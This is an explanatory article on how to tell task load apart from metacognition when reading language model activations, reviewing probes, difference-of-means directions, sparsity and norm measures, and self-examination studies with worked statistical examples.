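# Task complexity or metacognition: telling the two apart in language model activations

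## Why a harder prompt can look like a self-monitoring one

Metacognition is monitoring or regulating one's own thinking, as opposed to doing the task that the thinking serves. Psychologists study it in people through confidence ratings and similar reports. Researchers now look for it in large language models too, in part by recording a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. They may call a consistent change in this activity an activation signature, meaning a measurable pattern that marks a kind of processing.

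Suppose that a researcher gives a model the instruction "Solve this problem" and then, with the same problem, the instruction "Solve this problem while tracking your certainty and noting each change of strategy". The internal activity differs. Perhaps the model monitored itself under the longer instruction. But it also had more to do at once, and that alone could have changed the activity. The plain prompt and the monitoring prompt differ in at least four ways:

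| | Plain prompt | Monitoring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring requested | None | Certainty and changes of strategy |
| Operations | 1 | 3 |
| Length | 3 words | 13 words |
| Vocabulary | "Solve", "problem" | Adds "your", "certainty", "strategy" |

Load is the demand a task makes on the model. It grows with the number of operations the model has to keep going together and with how those operations depend on one another. An operation is one separately checkable thing that a prompt requires, such as keeping a running sum or rating each sentence. The monitoring prompt requires three operations that depend on one another. The certainty estimate has to change as the solution advances, and noting a change of strategy requires comparing the current method with the previous one. The word "your" in the prompt also adds self-reference, a mention of the model, which can occur without any monitoring.

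Prompts in published work can combine even more instructions. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used five wordings to induce self-referential processing. The original wording tells the model to focus on its own focus, stay with the present state, avoid abstract or third-person explanation, avoid giving the user instructions, feed its output back into its input, and follow all of this precisely. Perhaps two of these six instructions concern the model's own processing, while the other four constrain what it writes.

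### Object level and meta level

The standard framework for metacognition comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divide cognition into an object level and a meta level, distinguished by the direction in which information flows. Koriat (2015), in *Metacognition*, describes the object level as the basic operations of encoding, learning and remembering. The meta level contains a model of the object level. Monitoring updates that model with information from the object level, while control sends information back down to start, continue, change or stop an object-level process. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

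The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta level. Two department chairmen who discuss their departments exchange a lot of information, but neither is the meta level of the other. A system can also monitor without controlling anything, like a spy who learns about events but cannot affect them.

In the two prompts, working through the problem is object-level, or first-order, processing because it is about the task. Tracking certainty is second-order because it is about the system's own first-order processing. If falling certainty leads the model to switch methods, that is control. Suppose the prompt asked the model to keep a running sum of all the numbers in the problem instead of tracking its certainty. The model would have an additional, possibly demanding operation to perform, but the information involved would still be about the problem, so the processing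 would stay at the object level. Load can therefore rise without any monitoring, which makes a load explanation possible.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies a similar requirement to language models. It counts a report as introspective only if, among other things, the report comes from a representation of the internal state rather than a direct translation of that state into words. A hard problem might put a model in a state that makes the words "I am not sure" likely, but that would be a direct translation. To qualify as introspective, the report would have to come from a second state that represents the first.

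Monitoring does not have to be accurate to count as metacognition. Nelson and Narens treat introspective reports as data for a theory to explain, without assuming that the reports are true. In one of their experiments, people could study each item for as long as they liked, with instructions to continue until they were sure of recalling it. They were monitoring their learning, but badly, and later recalled 49% of the items. Whether a self-report is poor or fluent therefore does not prove whether monitoring took place.

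The language model literature uses "metacognition" more loosely. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition and note that many papers use the word for simply reflecting on an output and then revising it. A model that rereads its draft and corrects an arithmetic slip is checking a text, and it could do the same with someone else's draft. The instruction to reread and correct certainly adds operations, but it may or may not add monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense.

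### The residual stream, directions and probes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as the residual stream: every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. *ReflCtrl* (2025) writes out the two additions that each layer makes. Leaving out a rescaling step, they come to

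z(next layer) = z + attention output + MLP output

where z is the vector at one token position. The attention block moves information between positions. The MLP block, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time.

The residual stream does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and what one layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare its dimensions to memory or bandwidth. Their paper does not measure load, but the comparison suggests why load could leave a trace, because a model in the middle of three operations has more to keep in the stream than one in the middle of a single operation.

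A direction is a vector in this space. To obtain one by difference of means, a researcher runs, say, 200 monitoring prompts and 200 plain prompts, records the residual stream at a fixed layer and token position, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. In two dimensions, averages of (5, 1) and (2, 1) would give the direction (3, 0). The researcher can then measure how closely a new activation matches that direction, commonly with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used cosine similarity to test whether a model represented a particular word while writing about something else. On average, the similarity was higher after an instruction to think about the word than after an instruction not to.

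A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Training sets the weights so that the results match the labels on a set of examples, and the researcher then measures accuracy on examples the probe was not trained on.

Both methods find whatever separates two labelled sets, and the word "metacognition" comes from the researcher's label. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), for example, reports a direction that distinguishes self-referential processing, at 6.25% of the model's depth in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. What that direction encodes depends on all the differences between the prompts used to find it. *ReflCtrl* identifies a "reflection direction" and finds that activations along it correlate with the model's uncertainty.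 This correlation would be expected if the direction carried the model's assessment of its own state, but also if uncertain problems were the hard ones and the direction tracked the extra work.

Matching prompts on one property rules out only that property as an explanation for a difference in activations. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) compared tokens that come just before a model begins to reflect with tokens of the same form, such as full stops, that are not followed by reflection. The hidden states of the two groups separated clearly, and the form of the token cannot explain this. Difficulty still could, because a full stop in the middle of a difficult derivation has the same form as one after a routine remark.

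### The subtraction method

The reasoning behind such comparisons goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when the physiologist Franciscus Donders estimated how long a mental step takes by timing a task with the step and a task without it, and subtracting. Brain imaging researchers later adopted the idea. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer, describes the usual form, in which two conditions have similar inputs and similar responses, such as a button press, but differ in the processing between them. The researcher subtracts the activity in one condition from that in the other and attributes the difference to the extra process.

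This requires pure insertion, which Friston and Price define in *Modules and brain mapping* as the assumption that a researcher can add a process to a task without changing the existing processes or eliciting other new ones. They call their early belief that an activation belongs to the added process their "first misconception". *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) had already tested the assumption with object recognition and naming. If naming were a pure insertion, the inferotemporal cortex, which is involved in recognizing objects, would respond to an object in the same way whether or not the person also retrieved its name. The paper reports that retrieving the name changed this response profoundly.

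A comparison can fail more simply when the two conditions differ by several steps from the start. *Mind the gap*, a review of research on creativity, describes studies that subtract analytic problem solving from solving by sudden insight. The insight condition includes both reaching an impasse and restructuring the problem to get out of it, so the remaining difference cannot be attributed to a single operation. Similarly, the monitoring prompt adds two operations and the work of coordinating them, and it may also change how the model solves the problem. For instance, a model that has to report each change of strategy might change strategy less often.

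Even a clean subtraction can show only that a region is active during a mental process. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* points out that this does not establish the converse, that activity in the region means the process is under way. A signature of metacognition relies on the converse, because researchers would use it to infer from the pattern that monitoring is taking place.

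### The additive model

Imaging researchers later replaced plain subtraction with general linear models, as *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* recounts. These express a measurement as a sum of contributions. A small model of this kind shows how large the error from load can be:

y = a + bL + cM + error

Here y is the activation measure, for instance the projection of the residual stream onto some direction. L is the prompt's load, and M is 1 for a metacognitive prompt and 0 for a control prompt. The baseline is a, b is the change in y per unit of load, and c is the contribution of metacognition, which the researcher wants to estimate. The error averages to zero over many prompts.

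Write L_M for the load of the metacognitive prompts and L_C for the load of the control prompts. The expected value of y is then a + bL_M + c for the metacognitive prompts and a + bL_C for the control prompts. Subtracting gives

observed difference = c + b(L_M − L_C)

The term b(L_M − L_C) is the bias. It is zero only if load has no effect on the measure (b = 0) or the two kinds of prompt have equal load. It is unsafe to assume that b is zero, because some activation measures vary with difficulty. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) reports a pilot study in which a model's attention spread more widely over the input as tasks became more complex.

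If b = 2, L_M = 4, L_C = 1 and c = 0, with load on an arbitrary scale, the observed difference is 0 + 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, even though metacognition contributes nothing. With the same loads, the difference would also be 6 if b = 0 and c = 6, where metacognition accounts for all of it, or if b = 1 and c = 3, where load and metacognition contribute equally, so a single difference is not enough to distinguish these cases.

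The bias can also hide a real effect. For example, if load lowers the measure with b = −2, a true metacognitive contribution of 6 gives an observed difference of zero. So a null result from unmatched prompts is as hard to interpret as a positive one.

Fan (2014), in *An information theory account of cognitive control*, makes a similar complaint about brain imaging. In a Go/No-Go task, people press a button for most stimuli and withhold the press for a few. If 80% of trials are Go trials, then by Shannon's formula a Go trial conveys 0.32 bits of information and a No-Go trial 2.32 bits. Researchers usually attribute the additional brain activity on No-Go trials to inhibition of the response, but Fan suggests that it may reflect the 2-bit difference in information. His article is a theoretical proposal and does not settle which explanation is correct, but it shows that conditions can differ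 by a calculable amount in a quantity nobody meant to manipulate.

Collecting more data does not remove the bias. If individual measurements have a standard deviation of 10, then with 25 prompts in each condition and the numbers from the worked example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 0.5 to 11.5. With 2,500 prompts in each, it is about 5.4 to 6.6. The larger sample removes most of the random error but none of the bias, so the researcher becomes far more confident in a value that is wrong by 6. Using new problems and new wordings does not remove the bias either if every new metacognitive prompt also carries the heavier load.

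For a related reason, a more accurate probe does not help. The algebra above also holds if y, a, b and c are vectors. The difference-of-means direction is then c + b(L_M − L_C). If c is zero, this direction points along b, so it is a load direction mislabeled as a self-monitoring one. A probe that separates the two sets of prompts perfectly is then a perfect detector of load, and it will score just as well on held-out prompts because they differ in load in the same way.

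Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they adopted pattern classifiers, which serve much the same purpose as probes. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, looked for brain activity that represents the rule a person is following. They appeared to find it in the prefrontal cortex with a standard classifier analysis, but found nothing with a conventional analysis of the same data. The classifier result disappeared once they controlled for differences in reaction time between the rules.

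Their explanation depends on the sign of an effect. Suppose one participant is slower under rule A and another is slower under rule B. A conventional group analysis averages the two signed differences, and they cancel. Classification accuracy has no sign, so it is above chance for both people and stays above chance when averaged. Woolgar, Golland and Bode likewise attribute these methods' sensitivity to summary statistics without a direction. The same problem can arise in a study that trains a separate probe for each of several models. If the monitoring prompt is harder for some models and easier for others, load is balanced across the study, but every probe can still succeed by detecting load.

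In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein use the name "Decoder's Dictum" for the claim that if a classifier can decode information from brain activity, the activity represents that information. They argue that this claim is false.

Changing the design does help. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes two hypotheses as confounded where they make the same prediction, and adds a condition for which their predictions differ. For load and metacognition, that condition is a complexity-matched control, a prompt with the same load and format as the introspective prompt but no request for self-monitoring. Setting L_C to 4 in the worked example reduces the observed difference to c, which is zero. This still relies on the model being additive, meaning that metacognition contributes the same amount at every load, which a factorial analysis can test.

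### Length, sequence and accuracy

Matching load requires some idea of what load is, and three easier measurements tend to take its place.

Prompt length is the easiest factor to separate from load. A thousand-word story followed by "Who is the main character?" is a long prompt that requires one operation. "Describe rain in eleven words, arranged alphabetically" is short, but the count, the order and the meaning all constrain each other. Fan describes an arrow task in which a smaller display can demand more than a larger one. People see one, three or five arrows and indicate which way the majority point. Their reaction times fit a strategy of sampling a group just large enough to form a majority, and sampling again if the arrows in it disagree. With five arrows that all point the same way, the first sample of three always agrees, so the person scans three arrows, which is log₂ 3, or 1.58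 bits. With three arrows split two to one, only one pair in three agrees, so the person scans six arrows on average, which is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Fan's bits count everything that a person scans, including what they scan in succession, so they are closely related to load as defined here but are not the same quantity.

Prompt length can still affect activations by itself, if only because attention operates over more tokens, so the prompts being compared also need to be matched on length.

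The total number of steps is another substitute for load. If a prompt tells the model to add ten numbers one at a time and write down each subtotal, the answer is long, but at each point the model needs only the last subtotal and the next number, and the attention blocks can fetch the subtotal from the text already written. If the prompt asks for the sum and the count of primes together, with nothing written down until the end, the model produces fewer output tokens but has to keep more in progress at once. Load also depends on how the model carries out the prompt. Given the monitoring prompt, a model could solve the problem first and add a sentence about its certainty afterwards. It would then never carry all three operations together, and L_M would be lower than a count of the instructions suggests.

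The third kind of difficulty is low accuracy. A question about an obscure historical date requires one operation, and most models that get it wrong do so because they lack the fact. In people, too, a harder task need not produce more brain activity. *Effect of task difficulty on blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal* measured brain responses while participants judged the direction of motion, and found no effect of difficulty on the average response in the visual cortex or in most higher-order areas. Several earlier studies did find an effect. The paper's explanation is that attention may have risen with difficulty in those studies. The disagreement is unresolved, but a motion signal that is harder to see does not obviously give participants more to do.

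Equal accuracy is also weak evidence of equal load. A strong model may answer every problem correctly under both the plain prompt and the monitoring prompt, even if it runs three operations at once under one prompt and a single operation under the other.

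## Activation measures that follow task difficulty

Several common activation measures change with task difficulty even when the prompt doesn't ask for introspection, so load could well bias them. Most of the evidence comes from math problems and multiple-choice questions that models answered under ordinary instructions, such as a request for the final answer.

### Sparsity of the last hidden state

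Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured the residual stream at the last layer and last prompt token, just before the model produces its first output token. They call this vector the last hidden state. The vector is sparse if a few of its entries are much larger than the rest.

Their main measure is Top-k Energy, the share of the squared activations that belongs to the largest k% of entries:

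Top-k Energy = (sum of h² over the largest k% of entries) / (sum of h² over all entries)

where h is the value of an entry. They also used Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one entry differs from zero. A third measure, effective rank, treats each entry's share of the squared total as a probability. It takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares and divides by the number of entries, so it falls as the vector becomes sparser. For vectors with only four entries, the measures work out as follows:

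| Vector | Top-25% Energy | Hoyer sparsity | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Doubling every entry leaves all three measures unchanged, so they describe the shape of the vector and not its length.

Jin and colleagues raised difficulty in four ways, and the last hidden state became sparser each time. Two of these were using harder mathematics problems and adding answer choices. For the second, they expanded ten-option multiple-choice questions to 15 and 20 options by adding altered versions of some wrong options, for example with a sign flipped. Sparsity rose with each addition on average across 14 subjects. The extra options left the question itself unchanged but made the prompt longer.

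To test knowledge conflict, they paired questions with statements that either agreed with what the model had learned or contradicted it. One false statement gave "random variable" the definition of a programming variable. Top-5% Energy was about 0.06 higher with conflicting statements, and effective rank was about 0.03 lower. Finally, they varied context length by placing the same question after 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background text. Longer contexts made the states sparser, but only in the final layers.

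The effect of difficulty on sparsity depends on the layer in other tests too. At layer 8 of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, harder problems produced slightly less sparse states. The self-referential direction in *When Models Examine Themselves* lies in early layers, so a sparsity effect in the last layer does not by itself explain that direction.

### Level averages and single problems

Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five difficulty levels. The correlation between difficulty and each of the three sparsity measures had an absolute value above 0.89. This is probably a correlation across the five level averages, since they describe the effect as noisy on individual examples.

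Averaging raises a correlation because it removes most of the variation among problems of the same level. Suppose that the sparsity of single problems correlates with level at only r = 0.2. Level then accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of the variance, and the remaining 0.96 is variation within levels. Averaging 100 problems per level divides the 0.96 by 100 but leaves the 0.04 as it is. The correlation across the averages is then about

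√(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0096)) = 0.90

A correlation of 0.89 across five levels is therefore compatible with a weak relation for single problems.

The relation looks weak in DeepMath-103K, a larger collection that gives each problem a difficulty score from roughly 1 to 10. The correlation between difficulty and Top-5% Energy, apparently calculated across individual problems, was 0.27 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.13 for one with 3 billion. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the harder of two randomly chosen problems has the sparser state about 59% of the time in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one, compared with 50% by chance. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Jin and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they tested 10,000 problems, and with that many, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce p-values that small.

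They also tried using sparsity to sort individual problems, choosing worked examples for the prompt whose sparsity matched that of the problem at hand. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing method of choosing examples, a difference of seven problems out of 500.

A measure that sorts single prompts poorly by difficulty can still bias a comparison between two types of prompt, because the researcher averages over many prompts of each type. With the same correlation of 0.2, if 200 plain prompts were as difficult as level 1 and 200 monitoring prompts as difficult as level 5, their mean sparsity would differ by about 0.57 standard deviations, or nearly six standard errors. The researcher would see this clear difference even if metacognition contributed nothing.

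### The length of the hidden-state vector

Another simple measure is a vector's ℓ2 norm, or length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning makes the hidden-state vector longer.

They had models answer the same questions both with written reasoning ("thinking") and without it ("non-thinking"). They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of many feature directions, with most weights at zero. They called the features whose average activation increased most in the thinking responses "reasoning features".

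Their proof that the norm reflects these features makes four assumptions:

- The feature directions have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other.
- The autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state with little error.
- The average hidden state in a thinking response is a base, which non-thinking responses share, plus a reasoning component nearly at right angles to it.
- The reasoning features and the base features form separate sets.

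The first two assumptions make the squared length of the hidden state roughly equal to the sum of its squared feature activations. The third matters because of how lengths add:

‖base + reasoning‖² = ‖base‖² + ‖reasoning‖² + 2(base · reasoning)

The last term is zero when the vectors are at right angles. If the base has length 10 and the reasoning component has length 5, the total length is then √125, or about 11.2. If the two instead point partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.25, the last term is −25 and the total length is 10, the same as the base alone. Zhang and colleagues report that their measurements support the assumptions well enough for the argument.

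The reasoning component is whatever the thinking responses add to the base, but the same algebra applies to anything added at right angles to the base. An extra operation or self-monitoring could therefore also lengthen the vector.

Across layers, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the activation of the reasoning features in four models. Both quantities rise sharply in roughly the last quarter of the layers, so they would correlate across layers even if the norm did not vary between prompts. Better evidence is that the norm was higher in thinking than in non-thinking responses at the same layer. Zhang and colleagues also found that suppressing tokens with high norms harmed performance more than suppressing random tokens. This suggests that performance depends on those tokens, but it does not establish that their norms measure an amount of reasoning.

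The norm also correlated (0.52 to 0.67) with the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. So a longer vector might also accompany uncertainty about the next token.

The expected sign of a load effect depends on the measure and the token position. Jin and colleagues also found that the average absolute activation fell as problems became harder, so activations do not always get larger with effort. They looked at the last token of the prompt, while Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens in the response, so the two results do not contradict each other.

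### Changes across tokens and layers

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far the hidden state moves while a model writes its response. They used two distances:

change across tokens = ‖h(token t, layer l) − h(token t − 1, layer l)‖

change across layers = ‖h(token t, layer l) − h(token t, layer l − 1)‖

They combined these into one score for each response, called StALT. It averages the changes across tokens over the whole response, giving the most weight to the layers with the largest changes across layers. For the Qwen3 models they checked, making this weighting stricter hardly affected the results, so in practice the score seems to depend on one layer at each token.

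In models trained to reason at length, StALT was usually higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones. On MATH-500, a correct response from Qwen3-1.7B scored higher than an incorrect one about 78% of the time. The difference was smaller for questions that rely more on knowledge, such as history and law questions. StALT is therefore not a plain difficulty signal. Models fail more often on harder problems, which alone would lower the average score as difficulty rises.

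Furuya and Tanimura also changed how much reasoning the model had to do itself. They gave Qwen3-4B half of a worked solution, all of it, or all of it plus the answer. StALT fell among both correct and incorrect responses as they supplied more of the solution. Yet the overall average recovered almost to its starting value once the model had the full solution. This can happen because the share of correct responses grew. Suppose correct responses score 10, incorrect ones score 6 and half are correct, so the average is 8. If the scores drop to 9 and 5 but three quarters are now correct, the average is still 8. A comparison of monitoring prompts with plain prompts has the same problem if the monitoring instruction changes the model's accuracy.

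Switching on the model's thinking mode raised StALT on a set of mathematics problems with integer answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, StALT was highest with thinking mode off, even though thinking mode raised accuracy. The researchers suggest that the longer response contained many tokens devoted to recalling facts, which lowered the average, but they did not test this explanation separately.

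### Predictable states and difficulty probes

In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber measured complexity by how well a model can predict its own later hidden states. A more familiar measure, next-token prediction error, is high for a random string even though the string contains nothing to work out.

Their method inserts a layer into the residual stream that limits how much information can pass through. A learned predictor uses the earlier states to estimate what will pass, and the measure is the new information it fails to predict. The measure predicted the description length of formal languages that the model had to infer from examples, the complexity of mathematics problems, and whether the model's own chains of reasoning were correct. As with StALT, a change in the measure could accompany either a harder problem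 or a more successful attempt at it.

A probe can also learn to estimate difficulty, or something close to it, from hidden states. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate a model's score on a long benchmark from a few of the benchmark's questions. They took the last-layer hidden state at the end of each answer from ten models, mapped these states into a shared 32-dimensional space, and trained the mapping to predict whether each answer was correct. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning questions, the main axis of this space had a rank correlation of about 0.46 with difficulty.

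The training partly explains this correlation, because models tend to get difficult questions wrong. The result is good evidence that hidden states contain information related to difficulty, but not that difficulty dominates the original activations. The shared space also separated types of task, even among questions of similar difficulty. A probe that separates hard questions from easy ones might therefore work partly by detecting the task type.

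### General difficulty and simultaneous operations

None of the comparisons above varies the number of simultaneous operations while holding the rest of the task fixed. The answer-choice test by Jin and colleagues comes closest, because a model may have to compare more candidates. But the model could instead work out the answer first and then look for it in the list, in which case ten more options would add few simultaneous operations. Their other three manipulations change general difficulty, as do the benchmark questions in *Learning More from Less* and the mathematics problems that Herrmann and colleagues used. The description length of a formal language is more exact, but it measures the complexity of one rule, not the number of operations.

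*The Tell-Tale Norm* compares two ways of answering the same question, so the question's difficulty stays the same. Furuya and Tanimura supplied a solution, which reduced the number of steps the model had to do itself, but such steps normally follow one another. This is still relevant to load, because a prompt that adds operations will often be harder too. But the size of a load effect, b in the additive model, remains unmeasured for these activation measures.

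### Unfamiliarity as an alternative

Harder tasks are often also less familiar. Competition mathematics, questions with 20 options, false definitions and contexts of 64,000 tokens are likely to be rarer in training text than their easier counterparts. Jin and colleagues favour unfamiliarity as the explanation for their results, and they propose that models develop denser states for inputs they have mastered.

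To study this, they trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts and measured sparsity on the same training examples throughout. In their largest model, Top-5% Energy rose from about 0.275 to a peak of about 0.318 after 1,300 training steps, then fell to about 0.278 by step 5,000. Because the examples stayed the same, the change cannot be explained by a difference in what the examples required. Familiarity does not explain all of it either, because exposure to the examples grew throughout training, while sparsity rose and then fell.

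Their mathematical account attributes the initial rise to weight decay, a training rule that pulls parameters towards zero. But the training settings they list include no weight decay, so the account as it stands does not explain the experiment.

A test with short contexts gives more direct support for unfamiliarity. Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. Each question followed a true sentence about a related subject, a false one, or an unrelated word such as "Promotion". Average Top-5% Energy was 0.57 after the true sentence, 0.60 after the false one and 0.76 after the unrelated word. The unrelated word adds no operation and is shorter than a sentence, so neither load nor length explains the highest value well. However, an unrelated word is an odd way to start a prompt.

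The experiment with artificial facts also included a case in which fewer steps went with slightly more sparsity. According to the appendix, the facts in the medium test set follow from rules of three or more steps, while those in the hard set follow from rules of only one or two. At the last checkpoint compared, the largest model's accuracy was 63% on the medium set and 38% on the hard set, and its Top-5% Energy was slightly higher on the hard set (30.1% compared with 29.8%). Jin and colleagues explain that the short rules often allowed several valid answers. Ambiguity about the answer is therefore a third possible explanation, alongside load and unfamiliarity, and it would also fit the correlation between the norm and output entropy.

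Furuya and Tanimura's results are similarly mixed. When they trained Qwen3-4B on solutions to the problems they would test it on, StALT fell and accuracy rose slightly, which is consistent with familiar problems requiring less internal change. But StALT also fell on GPQA-Diamond, which they had not trained the model on, even though accuracy declined there.

Unfamiliarity matters when choosing a control prompt because an instruction such as "focus on your own focus" is probably rare in training text. If the control has the same number of operations but uses a common task, like counting the words in each sentence, the introspective prompt could still produce a sparser state just because its wording is unusual.

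## Self-examination prompts compared with descriptive prompts

Researchers often test whether an activation pattern is specific to self-examination by comparing it with the model's activations while it describes something else, such as a forest. *When Models Examine Themselves* relies heavily on this comparison. Its author, the linguist Dadfar, has made the data and scripts public.

### The "glint" direction

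The self-examination prompt asks the model "What are you?" and has it examine itself within one response in 1,000 numbered steps, which Dadfar calls "pulls". The open model Llama 3.1-70B wrote steps such as "Pulse: A gentle, rhythmic hum of internal processing emerges." Some versions of the prompt were neutral about whether the model has an inner life, while deflationary versions told the model it was only matching statistical patterns.

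To find a direction for self-examination, Dadfar recorded activations for the word "glint" in self-referential and descriptive contexts. Their cosine similarity was 0.96 and 0.97 within the two types of context, but only 0.53 between them. Dadfar concludes that the model processes the word differently when it examines itself.

The surrounding words could also explain the difference, since a passage about a model's processing uses different vocabulary from one about, say, sunlight on water. The direction has its strongest effect at layer 5 of 80, where the activations have passed through only five attention blocks and probably still depend heavily on nearby text.

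In a transfer test, Dadfar projected 40 new prompts onto the direction, 20 introspective and 20 not. The group means differed by 4.27 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95% confidence interval 3.08 to 6.51). If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between the means would misclassify fewer than 2% of prompts. The only prompt in the overlap was a non-introspective one about CPU architecture, which had a high projection because it used "processing" frequently. The vocabulary of the introspective prompts may have raised their projections in the same way, in which case the groups could separate this clearly without any monitoring.

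Introspective prompts also had 2.4 times the mean projection of deflationary ones. Dadfar takes this as a sign that the direction measures how much self-referential processing occurs. But if the deflationary prompts are requests for the same self-examination in mechanical terms, the two sets differ mainly in framing, with about the same load and requested monitoring. The direction would then depend more on framing than on load or monitoring.

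### Steering with the direction

Dadfar next steered the model by adding the direction to its activations as it wrote, and measured the density of introspective words in the text. In Llama 70B, the density rose from 13.84 to 16.59 under the neutral prompt and from 10.50 to 13.55 under the deflationary one, increases of 20% and 29%. The neutral figure excludes 9 of the 50 steered runs because they had fallen into repetition. Mechanical vocabulary hardly changed.

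In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people fund research projects, Dadfar gives the much larger figure of 24 times more introspective content at the same steering strength. This figure may measure something other than density. The increases of 20% and 29% are a better guide to the typical effect because they come from an experiment with 200 runs.

Steering increased introspective words and left mechanical ones unchanged. A direction that encoded only how much the model had to do would not obviously have this effect, so the result is some evidence against a pure load explanation. Steering also added almost no introspective words to an explanation of photosynthesis, a recipe or a piece of code, so the direction doesn't add them to every text. It could still encode a style of writing about oneself, which would affect the output only when the model was already writing about itself.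 Changing the prompt from neutral to deflationary had about twice the effect of steering (a d of 1.17 compared with 0.59), even though both prompts set the same exercise.

### Word counts and activations

The paper's main claim is that the words a model uses in self-examination correspond to its activations at the time. Dadfar tested this in 50 unsteered runs of Llama 70B by counting how often groups of related words appeared in each run and correlating the counts with activation measurements at layer 5.

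"Loop" words, such as "recursive" and "circular", correlated with lag-1 autocorrelation (r = 0.44), which is high when activations at successive tokens resemble each other. The number series 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, for example, has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, while 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 has one of −0.83. "Surge" words, such as "intensify" and "crescendo", correlated with the maximum norm in the run (also r = 0.44).

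In the descriptive control, the model used the same words to write about other subjects. Dadfar collected 25 texts for each group of words, five on each of five topics. The "loop" topics were roller coasters, knitting, music production, feedback systems and highway interchanges. These texts contained an average of 39 "loop" words, compared with 4.4 in the self-examination runs, but the correlation with autocorrelation fell to 0.05.

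Unlike the "loop" correlation, the correlation between "surge" and maximum norm also appeared in descriptive texts about ocean waves, electrical systems, crowds, physiology and financial markets. It was 0.60, or 0.58 after adjusting for text length. Dadfar therefore classifies "loop" as specific to introspection and "surge" as a general link between vocabulary and activations. Without this control, the "surge" result would have looked as convincing as the "loop" result, even though a correlation between self-description and activations can arise without monitoring.

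Dadfar repeated the procedure at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-32B and found three other pairs. "Mirror" and "expand" words correlated at 0.62 and 0.58 with low-frequency spectral power, which measures the strength of slow rises and falls in activations over a text. "Resonance" words correlated at 0.54 with maximum norm. In descriptive texts, the correlations were −0.09, −0.14 and 0.16 respectively. Mirror words were again more common in the descriptive texts, at 206 per run compared with 71 in the self-examination texts.

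Qwen also wrote "loop" and "surge", but its reported pairs use different words from Llama's. The Qwen experiment therefore adds findings from the same method but does not confirm the link between "loop" and autocorrelation. Dadfar reports that all nine main tests remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but did not preregister the word groups.

### Testing the difference between correlations

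In Llama, "loop" has a significant correlation during self-examination (p = 0.002) and a non-significant one in descriptive texts (p = 0.82). This doesn't establish that the two correlations differ. Fisher's test compares them directly. It first transforms each correlation:

f(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This gives 0.472 for r = 0.44 and 0.050 for r = 0.05. The standard error of the difference depends only on the two sample sizes:

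√(1/(50 − 3) + 1/(25 − 3)) = √(0.0213 + 0.0455) = 0.258

The test statistic is then

z = (0.472 − 0.050) / 0.258 = 1.63

which corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.10. A difference this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the true correlations were equal. For Qwen's "mirror" pair, the transformed values are 0.725 and −0.090, so z = 0.815 / 0.258 = 3.16, with p of about 0.002. The same calculation for all five pairs gives:

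| Model, words and measure | r in self-examination | r in description | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: "loop", autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| Llama: "surge", maximum norm | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen: "mirror", spectral power | 0.62 | −0.09 | 3.16 | 0.002 |
| Qwen: "expand", spectral power | 0.58 | −0.14 | 3.11 | 0.002 |
| Qwen: "resonance", maximum norm | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

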